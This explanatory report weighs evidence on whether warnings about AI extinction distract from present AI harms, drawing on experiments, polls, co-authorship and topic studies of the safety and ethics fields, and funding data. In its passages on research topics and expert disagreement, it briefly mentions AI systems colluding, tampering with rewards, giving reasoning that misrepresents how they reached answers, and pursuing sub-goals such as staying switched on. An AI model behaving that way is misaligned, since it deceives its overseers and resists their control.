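Participants spent only a few minutes reading five headlines and gave their ratings in the same session. Years of news coverage might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to it and stop noticing. By 2024, most participants had probably already heard the idea that AI could end humanity. If earlier coverage had distracted people from present harms, it would have affected the control group too, so comparing the groups would not reveal that effect.

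The experiments also don't show how people would divide limited money or time among the harms, because participants could give every harm a ten.

The control group in these experiments read nothing, but a newspaper that runs a story about extinction usually leaves out another story. The experiments can't detect that kind of crowding out. They also can't detect crowding out in a legislature or foundation, where a few people decide what everyone else works on.

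The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories make the public care less about everyday harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Does it work in reverse?

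Hoes and Gilardi could also have tested whether reading about present harms makes people care less about extinction, since one of their groups read only about those harms. They don't compare that group's views of extinction with the control group's in their article, and no other published experiment appears to have tested the question. Their data is online, so other researchers could make the comparison.

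News about present harms could either raise or lower worry about extinction. It might raise it, just as news about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms in Study 1. But the effect may depend on the harm. Someone who reads that chatbots invent court cases may decide that AI is too incompetent to threaten anybody, while someone who reads that AI is replacing programmers may decide that it is capable enough to be a threat. A good experiment would therefore test harms caused by AI's weakness separately from harms caused by its strength.

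### Which messages make people want to act?

Campaigners have a more practical interest in this question because they want people to sign petitions and call their representatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages about AI's dangers in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

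They used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message that people pick as most and least likely equally often scores about zero. Pollsters like the method because respondents can't call everything important, as they can with ratings.

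Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall, although it was fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, but the mental health messages did poorly in their test. One message caused much of the low score. In it, a user said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero.

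Their case for relationships comes mainly from a separate June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public over AI's risks, one works for the campaign agency Blue State, and one works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious interest in making extinction look like a weak topic, since they consider it a real danger. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing and audits that also help prevent catastrophes.

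The test doesn't measure distraction, because nobody rated their concern about jobs before and after reading about extinction. It also only compares the messages with each other, so the one that came last could still persuade many people. And the respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which people do rather badly.

Still, the result weakens the distraction argument, because if warnings of extinction rarely move the public to act, they probably don't use up much of its energy. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a Californian teenager and the lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it. They admit that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting interest.

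They suggest that extinction messages are weak partly because people tend to push away reminders of death. They acknowledge that this is a guess based on research into other subjects. The headline experiments count against a strong form of this explanation, since people who read about extinction came to find it more plausible.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spent 13 minutes arguing for the claim in its title. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

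They matched the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI will, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are too few to support any theory about experts.

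These people had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title, and they arrived far more worried than most. For comparison, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% to a similar question. The study had no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker was a co-author. It would be unwise to expect the same shift in a random sample of Americans.

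Kestin and Soares didn't ask about present harms, which is the main problem with using their results to assess the distraction argument. One more question about bias or lost jobs, asked before and after the hour on extinction, would have given them a small test of whether that hour changed how people saw other problems.

### What Americans feared in late 2026

The headline experiments took place more than two years before the alarm of September 2026, when leading AI companies called for slower development, so public opinion may have moved since. The most useful poll for comparing fears is from October 2026. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), these shares of Americans saw a "high risk" of each outcome:

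| Possible outcome of AI's growth | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Extinction came last even after weeks of warnings about it, which is evidence against the idea that it dominates public concern. Hacking, the top fear, is a concern in both fields. It is also similar to the most common choice in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 27% of whom put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns.

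The wording of a question makes a large difference. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but terrible could reasonably be concerned without considering the risk high. When the pollsters asked people to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

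People also seem able to want action on both concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers.

However, people who worry about AI often don't make it a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. If most of them neglected AI's present harms, campaigning against extinction is unlikely to be the reason.

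There is less evidence on whether September's warnings changed people's minds. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for slower development, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. The share who saw AI as bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but this could be chance because the margin of error was three points. Quinnipiac's pollsters found little change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

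Since 2023, fear of extinction has grown mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. In the October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%) and also of growing inequality (66% against 36%). If fear of extinction displaced other fears, Democrats might be expected to worry less than Republicans about social harms such as inequality.

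Both differences could come from a general distrust of AI, or of the companies and politicians who promote it, so they don't prove that one fear increases the other. Party averages can also hide what happens in individuals. A better test would ask the same people about jobs and inequality, in the same words, before and after a scare like September's.

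## How far apart are the two research communities?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely write papers together or discuss each other's work, but they are probably closer than the best-known statistics suggest. One study found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, and another found that 95% of papers don't engage with the other field. Both figures depend heavily on how the studies classified papers. The two fields also share several problems, and the top fears in a survey of experts on AI risk include concerns from both.

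### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "predictive policing". They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442.

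They then divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by the total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and only 9.5% mixed.

To study collaboration, the researchers linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They measured *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and found that 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same camp. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

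These three percentages fit together if, for every 100 links between the camps, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Safety authors then make up about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors 45%. If people chose co-authors without regard to camp, about 0.55² + 0.45², or roughly half, of the links would fall within a camp, so the actual share of 83% is well above chance.

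Roytburg and Miller tested this by comparing the real network with two kinds of random network, using 1,000 trials for each. In the first, they kept the connections between authors and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the second, they kept the labels and each author's number of collaborators but reconnected the authors at random. The real network had significantly more homophily than either kind of random network.

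### The authors in the middle

The study's network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In its table, 51% of them count as mixed, 27% as pure safety and 22% as pure ethics. About half of these regular contributors have therefore used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two completely separate communities.

The 83% homophily figure also can't describe collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, as Roytburg and Miller put it. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. If the network contained only pure authors, homophily would be 100%. Since about 17% of the links cross between camps, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other, though they don't explain how.

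The same problem probably inflates the 83% figure for homophily, because authors' labels and links come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also moves both towards the safety label. Assigning labels at random breaks this connection, so that check can't show how much of the homophily comes from it. A fairer test would label each author in a linked pair using only papers written without the other. Homophily would probably still be above half, but it would be surprising if it stayed at 83%.

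Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the camps as fragile. They write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between camps, but this figure comes from a table about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. With randomly assigned camp labels, the share was 86.4%. Almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same few prolific people to connect them, so we can learn little from this result about safety and ethics in particular.

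The length of these chains is more informative. This table gives the share of pairs that five or fewer steps of co-authorship connect:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

Fewer safety–ethics pairs are connected than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, so there is some distance between the fields. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author, so ethics looks more like scattered small groups here than a rival camp.

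### What the keywords miss

The choice of keywords creates errors in both directions. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a paper can be classed as mixed because of a single phrase. "Explainability" counts towards safety even in a paper about explaining to people why a bank refused them a loan. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any paper on machine learning.

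Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore added the language model to remove irrelevant papers, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with 91% and 94% of them. Keywords still determined which camp a paper belonged to.

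Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, blog posts and journals, which contain much of the newest safety research and much of what lawyers and sociologists write about AI. They compared work from computer science conferences, where the two fields may be most alike. A safety researcher who posts on web forums and a legal scholar who publishes in law reviews are probably further apart.

### Who discusses whom

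Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether researchers in one field pay any attention to work in the other. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. For ethics, they included everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. For safety, they combined an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from safety labs, AI companies and individual researchers.

They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and *integration* is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

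| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. (The model couldn't score 19 papers because their full text wasn't online.)

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see something useful in every mode. Confrontation can expose assumptions that a field has stopped noticing, such as whose evidence counts, but it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with their work and may keep their funding out of political fights, but it leaves each side with a caricature of the other. In coexistence, people include both sets of concerns without discussing where they conflict, as when a team assigns fairness to one member and alignment to another. This helps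 build coalitions, but problems that involve both concerns can be neglected. Bridging means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist or bridge. Only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers were confrontational, so these differences rest on small numbers. A larger difference is that 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics.

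The 95.4% sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score doesn't show a refusal. Someone who improves a measure of fairness has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Most papers on heart disease presumably don't discuss cancer either, and that doesn't mean cardiologists and oncologists are estranged. To judge whether 95.4% is high, one would need the same figure for two neighbouring fields that get along.

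The way the safety collection was built may also raise the number. It includes, for example, a 2023 paper on consistency models, a technique for generating images quickly. Such a paper would have little to do with either AI ethics or AI safety.

The model's scores are less reliable for the rare modes than for the overall pattern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but those figures no longer reflect independent judgements. It is safe to say that few papers engage with the other field, but the count of 59 bridging papers is much less certain, and the true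 number could be 40 or 80.

### Shared and unshared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labelled the risks and remedies in each paper by hand. Researchers in both fields worry about AI systems that nobody can explain, results that others can't reproduce, benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, and weak governance. But they often want different things from the same research. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant challenge a decision, while a safety researcher may want to look inside a model to catch dangerous behaviour before it happens.

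Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, software that manages workers, environmental inequality and automated decisions that people can't appeal. Safety researchers study outsiders who tamper with an AI system's reward signals, and systems that improve themselves, collude with each other or give written reasoning that doesn't match how they reached an answer. The two fields also use different methods. The safety papers contain almost no work that involves affected people in designing a system, and most techniques for tracing a model's internal workings don't appear in the ethics papers.

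The fields overlap most directly on human values. About a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. These bridging papers typically apply a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Confrontational papers often attack the same idea, arguing that nobody can combine disputed values into a single target.

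The two communities hardly engage with each other on engineering. None of the 91 bridging or confrontational papers deals with making systems robust to attacks and unfamiliar inputs, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. This is odd, because failure on unfamiliar inputs is one of the clearest technical problems the two fields share. Researchers who do engage with the other community mostly discuss values and governance, and leave out robustness, where a shared solution might be easiest to test.

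The two literatures seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their titles and abstracts year by year and found them growing more similar, mainly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers. Safety researchers may have taken up more social questions as chatbots spread. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also be making all scientific prose sound alike, and a measure of textual similarity can't distinguish between the two explanations.

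### Do priorities divide along the same line?

People can work in separate fields and still agree on what matters most. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, offers a rough test. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Among other things, each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. These came out on top:

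| Risk | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentrated power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, so even the top choice has only about twice the support expected by chance. The list also mixes topics from both fields. Weapons and dangerous capabilities are standard topics in AI safety, while concentrated power, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closer to research on societal impact.

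The experts' estimates of severity are mixed in the same way. They gave five risks a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so an economic harm can qualify while falling far short of what most safety researchers mean by the word.

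A divided panel could also produce a mixed list. If half of the experts cared only about safety topics and the other half only about social ones, the combined ranking would still alternate between the two. The experts claimed relevant knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks on average, which hints that the panel wasn't so neatly split. The data are public, so someone could check whether the people who chose dangerous capabilities also tended to choose concentrated power. The panel may not represent either field, since it consisted of specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered.

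Experts may disagree more sharply about whether people can control AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found one cluster that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent, but 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts not knowing the other side's arguments.

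### Is separation a problem?

There is a good case for keeping the two fields separate. A lawyer designing an appeals process for welfare claimants and an engineer tracing a neural network's internal workings don't need each other's expertise. Separate groups also make different mistakes, so one may notice what the other overlooks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh value this diversity and concede that bridging the fields could sometimes weaken meaningful regulation. Roytburg and Miller mention that engineers often find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to build into a system, which is a practical obstacle to bridging.

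The case against separation is that important work gets neglected or done twice. Some of the best examples involve fixes that interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would think the model had improved. Making a system both private and robust is also harder than making it either one alone, so a safety team and a privacy team could each succeed separately but fail when they combined their work.

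*Studying People to Study AI* describes how engineers built tools to explain AI decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with AI. When researchers tested this assumption on people, they found that explanations could lead users to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. The paper warns that research on AI safety and ethics could repeat this mistake on a larger scale if it designs technical remedies before studying how AI harms people.

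The two communities duplicate some of each other's research on testing. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that tools meant to detect whether a model is being truthful may be detecting something else, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Both groups are asking whether a test measures what its makers think it does, but mostly in separate papers.

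Neglect is harder to prove. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers across the three rare modes on whether AI systems that are safe individually will be safe together. For example, if several banks used trading programs built on the same model, all the programs might make the same mistake on the same day. This seems like a natural subject for both fields, but it is fairly new, and researchers might have neglected it even if they had been a single community.

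Dividing the work between the two communities seems sensible when their problems are separate, but risky when one group's solution changes the other's problem. They can stay separate, as a heart specialist and a kidney specialist do when treating the same patient, but someone has to check whether their solutions interfere with each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reach a similar position. They want researchers to work on shared problems rather than try to merge their communities or philosophies. The communities have different priorities and funders and may not want to merge, whereas a shared problem needs only a few people from each side who care about it. They suggest systematic studies of how safeguards interact and who is harmed when safeguards conflict. They expect that shared problems may eventually create shared communities, but they have no evidence of this yet, and they deliberately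 set aside cases where the two fields have incompatible goals.

Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly, which would expose trade-offs that separate tests miss. They also want conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. These sessions would certainly add links to a co-author network, but they might also produce papers in which each side writes its own half without bridging the two fields.

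### A joint conference

The most visible attempt to bring the fields together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It held its first conference at OECD headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, according to ICT4Peace. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, at UNESCO House in Paris in February 2026. The German research centre DFKI helped organise a workshop there on working across disciplines.

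The programme was broad. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on AI and human values that covered an index of human rights and an index of democratic values. The online Proceedings of IASEAI Conference list 58 items, including a study of which tasks people want robots to take over and another on protecting privacy in language models. That is still far fewer than the 1,775 papers that FAccT and AIES had published by mid-2025.

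Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in those proceedings, praise the association but point out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference, and found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others. People who come to a joint conference are probably more open to such collaboration than most of their colleagues, so the gap may well be wider elsewhere.

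## Do the two compete for money, staff and press coverage?

Work on catastrophic risk and societal impact don't seem to compete much for money, because they mostly get it from different donors. Both have received more money since 2023, though catastrophic risk has gained far more. Competition for staff is more plausible but harder to document, and there is little evidence on press coverage. Among nine AI companies, the three with the best grades for handling current harms also have the best grades for existential safety, although none does well on the latter.

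### Five indicators from 2023

In late 2023, a writer who worked in AI governance used five indicators to test the distraction argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer complained that hardly anyone on either side had looked at any data. The test was not neutral, because the writer admitted to being closer to the safety camp and the forum belongs to the movement that AI safety partly grew out of.

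The writer first considered policy and pointed out, as Swoboda and colleagues later did, that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had not neglected present harms. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference that year, though introducing a bill takes little effort. But the writer counted Britain's AI Safety Summit as weak evidence of distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about catastrophes.

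The second was how often people searched Google for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and well-known critics of AI companies. Searches for 11 of them rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. That proves little alone, because ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. The writer therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), searches for these four topics changed as follows:

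| Search topic | Estimated change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Emily Bender, co-author of *Stochastic Parrots* | +0.4 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 |
| Copyright | −0.3 |

For the other ten topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The writer mentioned only copyright as a topic that extinction might have drawn attention away from, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also reliably below zero. Searches for "AI ethics" rose considerably over the period, so if the model is right, interest in extinction slightly slowed their growth. The model could easily be wrong, as the writer conceded. For example, the Hollywood writers' strike could have raised interest in copyright at times when extinction was out of the news. Later search data make a large effect less likely, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches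 for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout 2023.

The third indicator was how many Twitter followers AI ethics advocates had. The advocates gained followers at least as fast after spring 2023 as before, and three of them, including Bender, had sudden jumps. The warnings about extinction may have helped them because reporters covering such warnings often want a sceptic to quote. But a famous critic can gain followers without the problems they criticise, such as faulty benefits systems, getting more attention.

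Grants were the fourth measure. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. It also renewed its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) at a higher annual rate. However, foundations take months to arrange a grant, so late 2023 was early to look for a change in grants.

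The last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and climate change might have drawn attention away from it. Its share of deaths has fallen over three decades, except in poorer countries, but might have fallen faster if people had worried less about the climate. The writer drew no firm conclusion from this.

Together, the five indicators gave the writer "some reason to think" that worry about extinction had not yet reduced the attention or resources going to present harms. That conclusion seems about right for 2023. The grant data were the most direct evidence and are also the easiest to update.

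### Two growing pies

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, explained why the two might not compete for money. She pointed out that most funding for research on advanced AI came from donors who cared about that problem in particular, such as Elon Musk. They would probably not have paid for work on biased software instead. She described funding for the two as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

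The two still have mostly separate donors. The largest donor to work on catastrophic risks is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It published its recent funding totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is one of 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

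The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the biggest commitment on the societal side, made jointly by ten American foundations. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a smaller European effort, whose grantees have fought biometric surveillance and the spread of data centres. It is harder to classify the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's grants, which BriefGlance's *Beyond the AI Race* (2025) covers, and those described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

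| Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M in 2024, $351M in 2025, over $1B expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M in 2025, $64M in 2026 | Gifts and grants, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI |
| Humanity AI | $500M over five years | Pledges for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security |
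| European AI & Society Fund | €10M | Pledges by 18 partners |
| McGovern Foundation | $75.8M in December 2025 | 149 grants, largely for using AI for the public good |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50M in 2025, $50M in 2026 | Grants to help local nonprofits explore AI |

Manifund's rows add up to about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is partly a forecast, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. It also includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience". That programme ranges from biological threats to AI's effects on young people, so it belongs partly to AI safety and partly to work on societal impact. Without the $250 million, the total would still have nearly tripled.

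These are also commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years.

If Humanity AI's partners spread their $500 million evenly, they would spend $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. The pledge is still larger than the one ten American foundations made in November 2023, when they announced just over $200 million without saying when they would spend it. But the money has gone out slowly. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports the first round, and Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community projects that September. According to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*, nine organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, got $500,000 each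 in the first round.

The ten foundations will make many of their grants through their existing programmes, so some of the $500 million may go to projects they would have supported anyway. The McGovern and OpenAI grants mostly help people use AI and do little for researchers who study its harms. The money available for critical research on societal impact is therefore probably much less than the table suggests.

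Funding for both fields has grown, but research on societal impact now gets a smaller share of the total. There is little sign that donors have moved money from one to the other. According to the LessWrong version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big AI safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from donors new to the cause. Most of the foundations that supported AI ethics in 2023 still support it.

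Some money has moved the other way. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient programme on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. A German investor's new €50 million AI safety fund covers AI's gradual effects on human development as well as loss of control. Coefficient also invests in AI safety and biosecurity companies and by default donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so some AI safety money may end up buying malaria nets.

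Public money is harder to compare. Manifund mentions a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research at Britain's AI Security Institute, to which companies such as Microsoft also contribute. In the United States, two government research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for interpretability and control research. Governments also fund a lot of research on AI's social effects, but often through ordinary grants in economics, law or sociology that nobody adds up as AI funding.

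Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the technology news site TNW. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion. If 1% of this went to research on societal impact, the field would get $370 million a year, more than three times Humanity AI's average.

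Coefficient's chief executive discussed a similar projection with Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. TNW raises the concern that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their valuations. Industry critics would have the same problem as safety researchers if they took the money, and might fall further behind if they refused it.

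### Are people scarcer than money?

In 2018 Krakovna thought AI safety was too small to drain talent from other fields. She also thought the two kinds of work attracted different people, since someone who cared most about social justice would probably choose to study bias.

The first half of that argument is out of date. Coefficient Giving now says that its work is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the groups it funds to attract top talent with higher salaries. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers individuals up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity, which is two fifths of what Humanity AI gave the whole AI Now Institute. A computer scientist who finds fairness and alignment equally interesting has a good financial reason to choose alignment, so fairness research could lose people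 even if it kept all its donors.

How often this happens depends on how many people are deciding between the two, and nobody has counted them. Recruiters seem to be looking for people outside that group. Coefficient gave $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also hopes that employees of AI companies will found new safety organisations. Few of these people would otherwise have studied biased hiring software, which supports the second half of Krakovna's argument only indirectly.

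AI safety organisations also compete with each other. The head of the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, another large funder, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt's website still listed no successor.

### Press coverage

Krakovna considered press coverage the one real trade-off. Most articles about advanced AI in 2018 were alarmist, often with pictures from the *Terminator* films, and she thought they led AI researchers to dismiss the problem. She wrote that she would be "very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether" and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

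Safety organisations have since done the opposite. The Future of Life Institute, which republished her article, released the pause letter five years later and now pays people to make videos and other content about AI safety. The topics it currently prioritises for that content include companies' race to replace workers, growing harms from advanced systems, and loss of control, so a single campaign may draw attention to both sets of concerns.

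Search and follower counts are poor substitutes for counting news stories. A proper content analysis would sort a sample of articles from before and after spring 2023 by the harms they discuss, with a separate category for articles that discuss both present harms and catastrophes. Without such a count, we can only guess whether coverage of extinction risk displaces other news about AI.

### Inside the companies

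Inside an AI company, the same executives divide staff, money and computing power between the two kinds of work, so Krakovna's argument about separate donors doesn't apply there.

Anthropic has partly merged the two. In early 2026 it combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by its co-founder Jack Clark. The Frontier Red Team tests what the most advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks and biology. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports a combined staff of about 30.

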